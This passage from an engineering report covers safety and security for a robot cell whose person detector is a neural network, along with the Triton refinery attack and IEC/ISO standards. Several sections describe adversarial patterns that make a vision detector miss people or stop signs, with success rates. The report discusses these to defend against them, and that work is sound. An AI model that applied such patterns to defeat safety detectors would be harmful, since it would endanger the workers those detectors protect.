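In 2017 intruders reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East and installed malware now known as Triton. Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022), written for the US Department of Energy, identifies the plant as the Petro Rabigh refinery in Saudi Arabia. The controllers were Triconex units, made by Schneider Electric and designed to shut the plant down when conditions became dangerous. They were the refinery's equivalent of the cell's monitor and cut-off, although they guarded a conventional process rather than an AI model.

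By May 2017, the intruders had entered the company's office network through a badly configured firewall. From there they reached the equipment that programs the safety controllers. On 2 June they accidentally tripped one of the controllers, which halted operations. According to Idaho National Laboratory, engineers blamed a mechanical fault, and the refinery restarted after a week. The intruders kept their access for another two months.

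On the evening of 4 August, six controllers began a safety shutdown. Each controller had redundant processors that checked each other's program code, and the copies no longer matched. The refinery was shut down for 10 days and lost about $938,000 in revenue, but the attack caused no physical damage.

Triton gave the intruders complete remote control of the safety system, according to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022). If the plant had then entered a dangerous state, the controllers might not have shut it down. According to the Department of Justice's 2022 press release *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, a US indictment alleges that the conspirators designed Triton to let the plant run unsafely while appearing normal. The indictment, which has not been tested in court,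 charges a man who worked for a Russian defence research institute, to which the US government attributes the attack.

The FBI attributes the shutdown to bugs in Triton, the attackers' malware. The check that caught them compares copies of a program, a classic defence against faults. Here it also exposed an attack, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that it would have caught a version of Triton without the bugs. The attackers don't seem to have wanted a shutdown. Investigators at the security company FireEye, quoted by TechTarget, noted that the intruders could have stopped the plant by much simpler means and instead made several further attempts.

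The June stop was the missed chance to discover the attack. E&E News, which interviewed investigators for a 2019 article, reports that Schneider Electric's specialists tested the controller on site and in their laboratory and found nothing very unusual. Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues at MITRE, a US research organisation, add in *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) that the plant consulted cybersecurity specialists only after repeated failures. They recommend training operators to consider an attack when a safety system develops a fault. In the cell, an unexplained stop should likewise prompt someone to check the access log as well as the relay.

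The FBI reports that after the August shutdown the attackers broke into a file server again to find out how the plant had responded. FireEye later found the same group inside a second critical facility, and the indictment alleges an unsuccessful attempt to hack a US company's computers in 2018.

Schneider Electric fixed the vulnerability in a new version of the controller in June 2018, but the FBI warned in 2022 that older versions were still in use. The FBI advised owners to keep safety systems on isolated networks, lock the controllers in cabinets, and send data out through a one-way gateway. Jeffries and colleagues also recommend protection that no network can reach, such as pressure relief valves and safety logic built from relays.

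Each Triconex controller has a physical key switch, and E&E News reports that the intruders could overwrite only controllers that somebody had left in "program" mode. The FBI now advises owners to audit the keys and to display an alarm whenever a switch is in program mode. A similar key on the cell's maintenance interface would stop the contractor from changing the stop distance over the network, provided the switch physically disconnects the memory that stores that distance. An alarm while the key is turned would also remind a technician who has left the bypass on.

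## Adversarial inputs, a problem both disciplines claim

A key switch can keep an intruder out of the monitor's memory, but the cell's camera captures whatever is in front of it. A suitable pattern on a person's clothing may be enough to make the neural network miss them, so an attacker doesn't need a password. Security engineers see such a pattern as an attack, while safety engineers see a detector that misses people, which they would have to guard against whoever was to blame. Prompts that defeat a chatbot's refusals are also adversarial inputs, but in the cell the input is a camera image.

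### How a small change flips an output

A trained model combines many small pieces of evidence. For example, a toy detector might multiply the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01 and add up the results. It reports a person if the total is above zero, and a picture of a technician scores 0.5. If every pixel changes at random by 1% of the brightness range, the changes mostly cancel out and move the total by about 0.01, so the detector still reports a person.

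Someone who knows the weights can do much better by darkening every pixel with a positive weight and brightening every pixel with a negative one. Every change then lowers the total, which falls by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1, to −0.5, and the detector reports that nobody is there. A human would hardly notice the difference.

Real networks are more complex than a simple sum, but for small changes to the input they often behave enough like one for this to work. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) suggests that this fragility may be inherent in models with very many inputs. If so, better training data alone would not fix it.

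An attacker who puts a sticker on an object can change only a few pixels of a camera image, but can change them a lot. The sticker has to keep working as the distance, angle and light change. In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) fixed a printed pattern to a stop sign on a private road and moved a vehicle-mounted camera towards it from 20 m away. Beyond 12 m the pattern had no effect. The detector got the sign wrong in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 m, and in every frame between 8 and 4 m. Within 4 m the error rate dropped to 46%, because the method used to design the pattern rarely allowed for such close views.

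### What TR 5469 keeps and what it hands over

Clause 8.5 of TR 5469, in the Bureau of Indian Standards text, divides malicious inputs into two types. Inputs of the first type break the software that runs the model, for example by containing more data than the software has room for. The clause leaves these to ordinary IT security standards, including IEC 62443. Inputs of the second type leave the software running normally but make the model compute a wrong answer. According to the clause, existing standards for systems without AI are not enough for this type, so the clause covers it.

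Under a note in TR 5469, the report covers achieving functional safety even when an AI-specific security threat is present, but not controlling the malevolent act. If somebody designs a jacket to hide its wearer from the cell's network, making sure the arm doesn't hit the wearer is within the report's scope, but keeping the designer out of the workshop is not. Dividing the disciplines by intent would have assigned both tasks to security.

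Part of the reason for keeping it is that an attacker isn't the only possible cause. The clause says that hardware failures, or noise already present in the input, may also shift a model's output considerably. The claim about noise calls for some caution, since random changes moved the toy detector's total a hundred times less than chosen ones of the same size, and the clause itself describes the affected models as generally robust against noise. Hardware faults are more worrying because they don't have to be small or random. A camera that loses a whole band of pixels, or a memory error in an important weight, could seriously distort the network's output.

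Under the clause, engineers should work out how an attack would affect functional safety before they choose countermeasures. In the cell, the effect depends on whether the network only slows the arm or also triggers the stop. The network's surroundings also matter, including the camera and any image processing that comes before the network. Keeping the model on a local computer isn't enough protection, because attackers have fooled models without knowing their internal details.

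The first mitigation in the clause is a supervision function that takes over when something goes wrong. In the cell, this is the monitor. The clause then describes several ways to make the model itself harder to fool, and published cases in which some of them failed.

Two other notes more bluntly describe the properties that protect a model from malicious inputs as contradicting those that ensure functional safety. One leaves the conflict to a higher-level judgement about whether the system is suitable. Neither gives an example. The wording is probably too strong, because a later clause lists adversarial training among the ways to check and improve the stability of a model's results, and safety engineers want that stability. But adversarial training also shows where the conflict comes from.

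### Adversarial training and its price

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its average error on a set of examples. Adversarial training reduces its average error on the worst nearby version of each example:

minimise over θ: average of [ max over δ, with |δ| ≤ ε, of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, x is an image, y is the correct answer, L measures the error, δ is a change to the image, and ε is the largest change allowed. In each round, the training program searches for the change that most increases the current model's error, then adjusts the weights to reduce that error.

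Adversarial training can reduce accuracy on ordinary images because the model stops using some helpful features. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) summarises earlier research that identifies these as features which predict the right answer on ordinary images but which small changes can disrupt. In the workshop, fabric texture might be one such feature, since a network could learn that a certain texture usually means clothing, and that clothing usually means a person. Adversarial training would make it rely less on texture and more on the outline of a body. It would then be harder to fool with a pattern, but it might miss a crouching technician whose outline is unusual, even though it would previously have detected her by her overalls.

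*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the accuracy of 186 adversarially trained image classifiers on unaltered images with that of ordinary models of the same or a similar design. The average loss in accuracy ranged from 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points across four benchmark settings. Counting only exact design matches narrowed the range to between 4 and 14 points. Two adversarially trained models were each about 0.4 points more accurate than their ordinary counterparts. Bunzel took the comparison figures from published collections instead of training each pair of models side by side, so some of the gap may come from other differences in training.

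Those models sort pictures into categories, whereas the cell's network has to find people in a scene. Wu and colleagues tested something closer to this. They trained one version of a YOLO detector on images of people with adversarial patterns, and another on stop signs with adversarial patterns. They then ran both on ordinary photographs:

| Detector | Average precision | Share of objects found | Success of a rectangular pattern on people |
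|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.562 | 51.5% | 68.5% |
| Trained against patterns on people | 0.539 | 49.9% | Not reported |
| Trained against patterns on stop signs | 0.539 | 50.3% | 67.6% |

The loss of accuracy on ordinary photographs is small, but the last column matters more to builders because it shows that training against the wrong patterns gives little protection. Training on stop signs cut the success of four attacks on stop signs from between 38% and 85% to between 9% and 19%. It did almost nothing against attacks using patterns on people, and the success of a square pattern rose from 58.7% to 64.6%.

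The loss of ordinary accuracy also depends on the training method. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) studies models that work out where a camera is by matching its view to stored pictures, which mobile robots can use to find their way. After three passes through the training data, two such models had lost 9.5 and 6.9 points of ordinary accuracy with plain adversarial training, compared with 2.2 and 1.4 with a gentler method. The gentler method later reached 47% and 55% accuracy under attack, with a loss of just under 5 points of ordinary accuracy. Plain training eventually reached 56% and 58% under attack, but it overtook the gentler method only after losing 13 to 14 points of ordinary accuracy.

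So the contradiction in TR 5469 is better understood as a trade, and some illustrative numbers show why the two teams may disagree about it. Say adversarial training raises the network's ordinary miss rate from 2% to 4% and cuts its miss rate for a hostile pattern from 90% to 20%. If f is the share of approaches to the arm in which somebody wears such a pattern, training reduces the total number of misses only when:

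0.70 × f > 0.02 × (1 − f)

This holds when f is above 1 in 36. In most workshops f would be far lower, and the safety team could reasonably object that the training doubles everyday misses to deal with something that may never happen. The security team could reply that an attacker chooses when to wear the pattern, so an average over all approaches is the wrong measure. Neither team can settle the disagreement with data, since nobody knows f. The disagreement matters much less if the system is designed so that a miss does little harm.

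### How the car industry divides the problem

Carmakers have one document for safety and another for security. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually called ISO/PAS 8800, covers unsafe vehicle behaviour caused by random hardware errors, systematic errors and "output insufficiencies" of AI elements. An output insufficiency can be a wrong answer from a network that runs as its developers built it. ISO/SAE 21434 covers attacks. A sticker that hides a stop sign is an attack that produces an output insufficiency, so it falls under both documents.

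ISO/PAS 8800 treats robustness as a safety property but contains little about attackers. In the final draft, ISO listed "robust learning" among the measures for safer training. No clause or annex title mentions attacks or cybersecurity, and the draft's table of related publications on AI safety includes ISO 26262 and TR 5469 but not ISO/SAE 21434. Hazard analysis is outside its scope, so the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle have to identify the possible consequences of a missed sign.

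A worked example from the British Standards Institution supports the same conclusion. In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, Hawkins (2025), who sits on the British committee that mirrors the ISO one, applied the specification to a detector that has to find stop signs in 95% of frames within 80 m. The detector has to perform well despite rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign, but the listed conditions don't include an attacker. A sticker might count as damage or obscuration, but the robustness requirement covers variation within expected bounds, not the worst pattern someone could print. A detector could pass in every kind of weather and still miss the sign that Wu and colleagues tampered with. Hawkins notes that the example leaves out some of the specification's requirements, so it doesn't prove that ISO/PAS 8800 excludes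 attacks.

On the security side, ISO/SAE 21434 by design prescribes no particular technology. *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) explains that the criteria for rating harm in its threat analysis derive from ISO 26262, a functional safety standard. A security team following ISO/SAE 21434 could therefore rate the sticker as a serious threat and call for a control, but it would have to look elsewhere for a way to make the network resist stickers.

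Practitioners tend to treat adversarial inputs as a security problem. *The Interaction between "Artificial Intelligence" and "the Safety and Security of Cyber Physical Systems"* (Wooderson, Ward and Nakanishi, 2025) lists stickers on road signs among the security risks of AI, and ISO/PAS 8800 among the safety standards. This classification is notable because Ward heads functional safety at HORIBA MIRA, a British vehicle engineering company, and Wooderson is its chief engineer for cybersecurity. A draft European standard on the cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems, prEN 18282, also explicitly covers adversarial inputs.

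Pavlitska and colleagues instead ran a hazard analysis and a threat analysis side by side on the same kind of driving network. The hazard analysis produced the safety goal that the network should withstand manipulated inputs. The threat analysis produced a scenario in which a sticker on a vehicle makes the network report an empty road. They rated the scenario's impact as high and its feasibility as medium, since the attacker has to get close to the vehicle. They traced both results to the network's sensitivity to small changes. The ratings are their own judgements and they didn't test a real network, but the exercise gives the safety team a specific scenario to design for and the security team a statement of what the network must still do under attack.

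The division may change. ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026 and is planning a series of full standards, including a vocabulary and a part on general requirements, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*. The proposed scope of the series is unsafe behaviour due to "AI errors", which could include errors that an attacker provokes, depending on how the vocabulary defines the term.

### One jacket, by chance and on purpose

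A technician comes to work in a patterned jacket that happens to hide her from the cell's network, like the sticker in the earlier example. In a second version, the former contractor designed the pattern to defeat the network and got it printed on the company's new work jackets. Either way, the arm doesn't slow down, but the monitor still stops it in time because the distance sensors don't use images.

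The monitor will rarely fail while someone happens to be wearing the jacket, but the contractor can make the two coincide by putting the jacket on everyone and then switching on the bypass.

In a third version, the technician knows what the jacket does and wears it because she is tired of the arm slowing down. TR 5469 allows engineers to leave out protection in some cases where the only possible victims are also the only possible attackers. That exception doesn't apply here because other people could be the victims, as the contractor's version shows. Her behaviour is foreseeable misuse, which the designers have to consider anyway.

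| Control | Jacket worn by chance | Jacket designed to deceive |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor with distance sensors | Helps | Helps, unless the attacker also disables it |
| Alarm when a tracked person vanishes from the image | Helps if the network detected her first | Helps if the network detected her first |
| Testing new work clothing in front of the camera | Helps | Helps with company clothing, but not with a jacket from outside |
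| More training pictures of varied clothing | Helps | Helps little, because the attacker can look for another pattern |
| Adversarial training | May help, but may cause other misses | Helps against patterns like those in training |
| Changing the detector at random for each frame | May help, if the detectors make different mistakes | Helps, because the attacker cannot tailor a pattern to one detector |
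| Keeping the network's weights secret | No help | Some help, but patterns made for other models may still work |
| Locking outsiders out of the workshop | No help | Helps only if the attacker has to come in |

AdROD, Wu and colleagues' defence, combines two of these controls. It uses random numbers to generate a varied set of detectors for each frame, then merges their results. It needs no adversarial examples in training. With ten detectors, the success rates of patterns on people fell from 69% and 59% to 17% and 9%. In one series of tests on stop signs, attackers who knew everything about the design except the random numbers raised their success rate only slightly, from 20% to at most 26%. Average precision on ordinary photographs still fell to 0.541, and running ten detectors cut the speed from 67 frames per second to about 5.

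A mode that needs less computation runs a single detector and adds the others only when a tracked object disappears for three frames in a row. It responds to a disappearance whatever the cause, so the alarm in the table helps with both jackets. In the outdoor test, the attack succeeded in 5.8% of frames with this mode, compared with 2.5% with the full version. But the detector had been able to detect the stop sign from a distance, before the pattern took effect. The cell's overhead camera films everyone from roughly the same height, so a jacket may work from the first frame, and the tracker cannot register the disappearance of a person who was never detected.

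The builders would do well to start with the controls that help in both cases, because those controls don't depend on guessing anyone's motives. The monitor is the most important of them, although only the pressure-sensitive mat would protect a technician wearing such a jacket who crouches below the monitor's sensors.

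## How safety and security standards hand work to each other

The most important finding in the builders' threat analysis is that an intruder who gets into the maintenance interface could change the monitor's stop distance. This affects a safety function, but security engineers are the ones who know how to fix it. Several standards cover this kind of overlap, and most of them require one team to notice the problem and then refer it to another document.

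### One requirement and two recommendations

The safety team would start with IEC 61508. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016*, a chapter by the safety researcher Peter Ladkin, quotes every clause on security in the edition now in force. Under clause 7.4.2.3, engineers "shall" determine hazards under all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, including faults, foreseeable misuse and "malevolent or unauthorised action". In IEC standards, "shall" marks a requirement, so the safety team can't leave out the altered stop distance on the grounds that intruders are another team's responsibility.

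The next step is weaker because it is only a recommendation. If the hazard analysis identifies a foreseeable security threat, engineers "should" carry out a threat analysis. Clause 7.5.2.2 also only recommends a vulnerability analysis, which is meant to turn the threats into security requirements. The notes refer readers to IEC 62443 for guidance on both. A builder could write down that an intruder might change 1.0 m to 0.2 m, do neither analysis, and still comply with these clauses as written.

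The rest of the standard adds little. Part 2, on hardware, doesn't mention security. Part 3, on software, requires suppliers to detail in their safety manual any security measures they have taken against listed threats, but doesn't require them to take any. Ladkin concludes that IEC 61508 requires no specific action to improve security.

"Reasonably foreseeable" is also open to argument, but the cell's builders could hardly call misuse of a maintenance interface unforeseeable, given the cases already on record. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* summarises weaknesses that Chatham House, a British research institute, recorded at nuclear power plants in 2015, including unchanged default passwords and contaminated software updates. In 1992 a contractor doing remote maintenance passed malware into a plant's control system through a private network link, and the link's careful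 design helped the malware get through.

A note to clause 7.4.2.3 tells engineers to consider whether a safety function could create a new hazard by activating, even when there is no real danger. For example, an intruder who raises the stop distance to 3 m makes the arm stop more often. The extra stops are harmless if the arm holds its load when the power goes off, but they could injure someone if it drops a heavy part.

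### Where the assessment becomes mandatory

IEC 61511, the version for process plants, is stricter. Clause 8.2.4 says that a security risk assessment of the safety system "shall be carried out". The assessment must describe:

- the devices it covers, including any connected to the safety system
- the threats, including unintended events caused by human error
- the possible consequences and their likelihood
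- the measures taken against the threats, and any further risk reduction needed

The assessment must also consider each phase from design to maintenance. Clause 11.2.12 then requires the design to be resilient against the identified risks. This closes the gap in IEC 61508, because the plant's engineers must address the threat as well as record it. The clause is still current, since the set of IEC 61511 documents that IEC (2026) put on sale in February contains the 2016 text of Part 1 with its 2017 amendment.

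Other clauses apply almost directly to the altered stop distance. Staff may switch write access on or off only through a managed process with documentation and measures such as authentication. They may override a sensor's reading with a fixed value while the safety system is in service only if procedures and access security are in place. Any override must be announced or set off an alarm. A worked example in the guidance uses software that records who changed the safety program, when, and what they changed.

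According to a note to clause 8.2.4, a supplier often can't do the assessment alone. The plant's owner usually knows what connects to the safety system and who can physically reach it, so the obligation can rest with the owner. The robot cell's manufacturer has the same problem, since it doesn't know whether a customer will connect the maintenance interface to the office network.

Ladkin still considers these clauses too weak to eliminate any of the weaknesses on the Chatham House list. IEC 61511 requires access control, for instance, but gives no guidance on who should have access. Some plants might give it to their security guards. Guards can patrol in pairs and watch each other, but a guard can't necessarily see what a colleague is typing, even from beside the keyboard.

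IEC 61511 covers process plants, so builders of a robot cell can't rely on it. Their nearest equivalent is IEC 62061, which covers the safety-related controls of machines. IEC (2021) lists "specific measures for security aspects" among its exclusions and refers readers to IEC TR 63074. That report has since become a technical specification, IEC TS 63074, which carries more weight than a report but less than a full standard. It identifies the parts of IEC 62443 that matter to designers of machine safety controls.

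| Document | What happens to the finding | Where the work goes next |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508:2010 | The hazard analysis must consider it; a threat analysis is recommended | IEC 62443 |
| IEC 61511:2016 | A security risk assessment is mandatory, and the design must be resilient | IEC 62443 and other security guidance |
| IEC 62061:2021 | Security measures are outside its scope | IEC TS 63074 |
| IEC TS 63074 | It relates the threat to the machine's safety controls | IEC 62443 |

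All four routes lead to IEC 62443, whose security levels describe attackers rather than the injuries they could cause. The security team can use the series to work out how to protect the maintenance interface, but the safety team has to explain why the stop distance matters more than, say, the conveyor's speed setting.

### The third edition of IEC 61508

A new edition of IEC 61508, in preparation for years, will keep the same division of work. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), the final text of Part 1, states in its scope that, outside the hazard and risk analysis, the series does not provide normative (binding) "requirements for malevolent action arising from a security risk". The scope refers to IEC 62443 and the ISO/IEC 27000 family for security, and to IEC TR 63069 for coordinating safety and security.

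The edition isn't out yet. The final vote on Part 1 closed on 13 November 2026, and the catalogue still listed the document as in development after that. The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development* page.

An earlier draft, which national committees voted on between February and May 2025, went further. In it, IEC added that if a security assessment finds a reasonably foreseeable risk, "it is essential that measures be taken" in all relevant phases of the system's life. For the cell, this would have connected the finding to an obligation to act on it, although a requirement in a standard normally uses "shall" rather than "essential". The summary of the 2026 text doesn't contain the sentence, but it may have left it out, so builders would need to check the published clause before concluding that the committee dropped it.

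The 2025 draft also covers trained models, using the three classes from TR 5469. Class I technology can follow IEC 61508 alone. Class II needs the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440, which is also unfinished. The draft has no equivalent provision for Class III software, though the integrity levels still apply to the hardware that runs it.

### The security environment

IEC TR 63069, which the new edition cites for coordination, is a May 2019 guide to using IEC 61508 and IEC 62443 together. Its central idea is the *security environment*, which it defines as an area of consideration where all relevant security countermeasures are "in place and effective". Security specialists establish this environment, and safety engineers then analyse hazards inside it, assuming that the countermeasures work.

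As Ladkin reconstructs it, this takes four steps in practice. The security team assesses the risks and chooses its measures. Together, those measures make up the security environment. The safety team then does its own risk analysis, assuming that the measures work, and the rest of development follows from that analysis. In the cell, the security team would replace the factory password, restrict the maintenance interface and add the keyed code. The safety team would then treat the 1.0 m as fixed and calculate whether the sensors, monitor and brakes are dependable enough to enforce it.

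There are good reasons to divide the work this way. A safety engineer who can't assume that the stop distance is 1.0 m has to analyse the cell for every value an intruder might choose, and then for every altered program, forged reading and bypassed relay. The analysis soon has no fixed system to describe. Few engineers are expert in both failure rates and cryptography, and a hazard analysis that includes amateur security work may be worse than one that leaves security out. Safety and security evidence also go out of date at different rates. If the safety case relies on the statement "only authorised people can change the stop distance", the security team can replace a weak keyed code with a stronger one without reopening the calculation of relay failures.

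Engineers routinely rely on assumptions like this. When they calculate the cell's braking distance, they assume that the floor is level and that the power supply stays within its limits. But a floor stays level without anyone defending it, and somebody can check it in a minute with a spirit level. "All relevant countermeasures are effective" is a much broader claim, and adversaries keep trying to make it false.

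### Ladkin's objections

Ladkin began criticising the report before it came out. Ladkin (2018), in *"Protected" Environments*, describes a control computer in one building and the turbine it controls in another, with cables and signal repeaters between them. If engineers may assume that the whole arrangement is secure, they'll add a checksum to the messages to catch noise but see no need to encrypt them. An employee with access to a repeater can then sit in the middle and alter the messages. (Strictly, the missing protection is a keyed code like Alice's, because encryption hides a message but doesn't by itself stop somebody from changing it.)

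Both teams followed their own rules. The safety engineers assumed they were inside a secure area, so they left out the protection that would have made it secure. The security team may never have known that the messages could move a turbine.

He also asked the mailing list whether anyone knew of a civilian safety system with a security environment that impenetrable. He argued that standards are supposed to reflect the state of the art, so a guide shouldn't rely on something that hardly exists. Asking a mailing list can't establish how rare such environments are, but the question is fair given the long record of breached plants, including the one attacked with Triton.

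The objection in his 2019 post is more damaging. The safety team can reasonably assume that security is assured only if somebody has tried to make sure of it, and Ladkin found nothing in the report that required anyone to check that the security assessment was complete. If the security team never thought of the update channel, the environment has no countermeasure there, but the safety team will still assume that it does. Ladkin kept to both criticisms after the report was published. *IEC TR 63069, Security Environments and Security-Risk Analysis* (Ladkin, 2020) calls the notion of a security environment "overly-strong" and the accompanying risk analysis incomplete.

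Some of Ladkin's complaints are about wording. The report describes the environment as a collection of countermeasures but also gives it a perimeter, which a collection doesn't have. It lists 12 terms with more than one definition across the safety and security standards, whereas his own project counted 68. The perimeter question also matters in practice. If a technician takes her laptop home at night and plugs it into the cell during the day, the builders need to know whether it's in the environment.

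Ladkin prefers a definition from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, which ties the environment to an explicit list of assets, threats and possible attackers. For the cell, the list might include an outsider on the office network and a former contractor who remembers a password, but not a corrupt employee at the manufacturer. The safety team could then see that nobody has promised to protect the monitor from malicious updates. It could ask the security team to extend the list, or add the pressure-sensitive mat, which doesn't take updates.

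This keeps the division of labour and drops only the word "all". It requires more paperwork, and a list can also be incomplete, but a reviewer can read it and notice what's missing.

### When the assumption fails

A broken security assumption can make a machine unsafe without anyone noticing. If the contractor gets around the keyed code and sets the stop distance to 0.2 m, the arm will stop too late, but the stop function's documented safety integrity level will stay the same.

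The failure also affects more than one safety function. If ten robot cells in a factory share one security environment, their safety cases all depend on the same assumption, and one stolen password can undermine all ten. Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure and would normally estimate how often it happens. Here they have no field data for an estimate, so they tend to leave the shared assumption out of the calculation.

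The builders can limit the damage by treating the assumption like any other part that may fail. The safety case would state it in a checkable form, such as "nobody can change the stop distance without a technician's key". It would name the person who maintains the assumption and the events that require a new review, such as a newly published exploit or a technician leaving the company. It would also describe what still protects people if the assumption is false. In the cell, that protection is the mat, or a stop distance set by a physical component that software cannot change.

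The third edition of IEC 61508 will refer readers to a report that IEC is already working to replace. The replacement, a technical specification called IEC TS 63069, was still in progress when Belliardi listed the committee's projects in May 2026. Its working group had 57 members, and Belliardi remarked that the work "is a challenge by itself". Belliardi also reproduces a sentence from the draft of IEC 62443-1-1 that suggests a less strict division between safety and security, in which engineers should include cyber security in the overall hazard analysis and address it throughout the safety lifecycle.

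### Putting attacks into a fault tree

The most direct way to follow that advice is to add attacks to a diagram that safety engineers already use, the fault tree. A fault tree starts from an unwanted event and works backwards to its causes. An OR gate means any one of the causes below it is enough, and an AND gate means all of them have to occur. Attack trees use the same gates for the steps of an attack, so engineers can attach an attack tree to a fault tree.

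In the cell, the unwanted event is the arm hitting someone. This happens only if the network fails to slow the arm and the monitor also fails to stop it, so there is an AND gate at the top. Under each of these failures is an OR gate.

| The network fails to slow the arm | The monitor fails to stop the arm |
|---|---|
| It misses a person by mistake | The relay sticks |
| Someone wears a pattern designed to hide them | A distance sensor reads too far |
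| An intruder has altered the weights | A technician has left the bypass on |
| | An intruder has cut the stop distance |

Any cause on the left combined with any cause on the right can lead to an injury, which gives 3 × 4 = 12 combinations. A safety team working alone would find the three that involve only accidents, and a security team working alone would find the two that involve only attacks. Both would miss the other seven, which combine an accident with an attack, for example a sticking relay with a hostile pattern.

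The builders can extend the tree downwards. "An intruder has cut the stop distance" becomes an AND gate over three steps: the intruder reaches the maintenance interface, logs in as a technician, and gets the monitor to accept the new value. They can put a control at each step. If the same login also lets the intruder switch on the bypass, that step appears in two branches, so protecting the login is more useful than it looked from one branch alone.

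Adding numbers is harder, because accidents have probabilities and attacks mostly have feasibility ratings. One option is to calculate the chance of injury once an attack has succeeded. Suppose the network misses a person on 2% of approaches and the relay sticks on 1 demand in 1,000, independently. Both failures coincide on 0.02 × 0.001, or 2 approaches in 100,000. If an intruder has cut the stop distance, only the network protects the person from the arm, and it fails on 2% of approaches. An injury is then 1,000 times as likely as it is from the two accidental failures. This calculation shows the builders what they would be relying on after an attack, though not how likely the attack is.

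These trees contain only the attacks that somebody thought of, so they have the same completeness problem that Ladkin found in the security environment. They also grow quickly, because one relay fault may sit beside a dozen ways of logging in. A plain tree doesn't show the order of steps, though an intruder may have to switch off an alarm before doing anything else. The branches need different experts, so the teams have to maintain one diagram together for as long as the cell is in use and update it after every new exploit.

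### Starting from the loss

William Young and Nancy Leveson developed STPA-Sec from Leveson's earlier safety method. It starts with the losses that the owner can't accept, rather than with faulty parts or known attacks. Analysts draw the system as a set of controllers that give commands and receive feedback. For each command, they ask how it could be dangerous if it is missing, comes at the wrong moment, ends too soon or lasts too long. They look for causes only after this, and they consider accidents and deliberate interference together.

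In the cell, the monitor gives the "stop" command. It's dangerous if the monitor fails to give it when a person is within the limit, which could happen because of a dirty sensor, a specification that omitted crouching people, or an altered stop distance. It may also be dangerous to stop while the arm is holding a heavy part over somebody, the kind of case the note in IEC 61508 addresses. Analysts should also look at the humans who give commands. The production manager who wants fewer stoppages is a controller in this sense, and his pressure on the technicians may explain why someone sets the distance to 0.2 m.

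The method suits early design, when there are no components to analyse yet. It doesn't estimate likelihoods, so the builders would still need failure rates and feasibility ratings to decide what to fix first.

### Emergency access against login

Joint analysis often finds conflicting requirements. IEC TR 63069 has a clause on trade-off analysis, and Ladkin's chapter mentions a German "application rule" that also considers interference between the goals of different kinds of protection. General guidance helps builders only so much, though, because the right choice depends on what the control does in a particular emergency.

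Login requirements can conflict with safety. Security engineers want everybody to prove who they are before giving the robot arm a command, and they want accounts to lock after a few wrong passwords, but a worker who sees the arm moving towards a colleague has no time to type anything. Under IEC 61511, which partly addresses this conflict, engineers should install any bypasses a plant needs so that alarms and manual shutdown keep working. Applied to the arm, this means requiring a login for the maintenance interface but not for the manual shutdown button.

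A useful rule of thumb is to require a login for commands that reduce protection but not for commands that increase it. Anyone may stop the arm, but only a technician may restart it, shorten the stop distance or switch on the bypass. This also lets anyone halt production, which an intruder may want to do. The builders can reduce that risk by making the stop button a physical switch next to the arm, so that anyone misusing it has to be in the workshop, where other people will see who pressed it.

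The rule fails when safety requires movement. Suppose the arm has stopped with a technician's hand pinned against the bench. Cutting the power was right, but now her colleagues have to move the arm away, and the controls are there to prevent it from moving near a person. If they can only move it through the maintenance interface, they need a login immediately, perhaps on a night shift when no other technician is in the building. An emergency password on the wall would give them access, but the former contractor could use it too.

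A mechanical brake release solves most of this problem because it lets two people push the arm aside by hand, with the motors off and no computer involved. Where the equipment is too heavy for that, the owner could provide an emergency login that works at once but only at the machine, allows only slow movement, and sets off an alarm. This login would rely partly on detecting misuse rather than preventing it, which is acceptable for slow movement in front of witnesses but not for changing the stop distance.

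### Patching against recertification

Suppose a researcher publishes a flaw in the software that checks passwords on the maintenance interface. The supplier has a patch within three days. The security team wants to install it that afternoon, but the safety assessors approved a particular configuration, and reviewing the new one will take them 90 days.

Both teams are worried about real dangers. Suppose installing the patch without review has a 1 in 200 chance of disturbing the stop function. Patching at once is then less risky than waiting if the chance of a harmful attack during the 90 days is 1 in 50, but more risky if it's 1 in 1,000. Nobody knows which figure is closer, and the chance of an attack may change as the exploit spreads.

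The builders can avoid choosing between the two by unplugging the maintenance interface from the network, leaving the monitor's software alone, and installing the patch after the review. The owner loses remote diagnostics for three months, which is inconvenient but not dangerous. This works only if someone planned for it and the machine can operate without its network connection.

Better still, the builders can design the system so that most patches never touch the safety function. If the login software runs on a separate computer from the monitor, and the connection between them can carry only a few checked commands, the assessors can approve the connection once and let the security team patch the login software whenever it likes. The assessors will want proof that the separation holds even if an intruder takes over the login computer. That proof costs money up front but avoids a 90-day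 review each time someone finds a flaw in the login software.

A flaw in the monitor is harder to deal with, because patching it changes the safety function. The review can be smaller if the developers recorded which requirement each part of the program serves, since the assessors can then concentrate on the parts that the patch affects. The review of a retrained neural network can't be narrowed this way, so it helps a great deal that the network is outside the safety function.

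Standards committees are still working on the security half. Belliardi's list of projects includes IEC TS 62443-2-3, on patch management for automation systems, which is to replace an existing technical report. Even with a good patching procedure, the owner must decide what to do in the weeks between the patch and the review. The safety and security teams should agree on this before the first flaw appears.

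### Halting a compromised task against keeping it running

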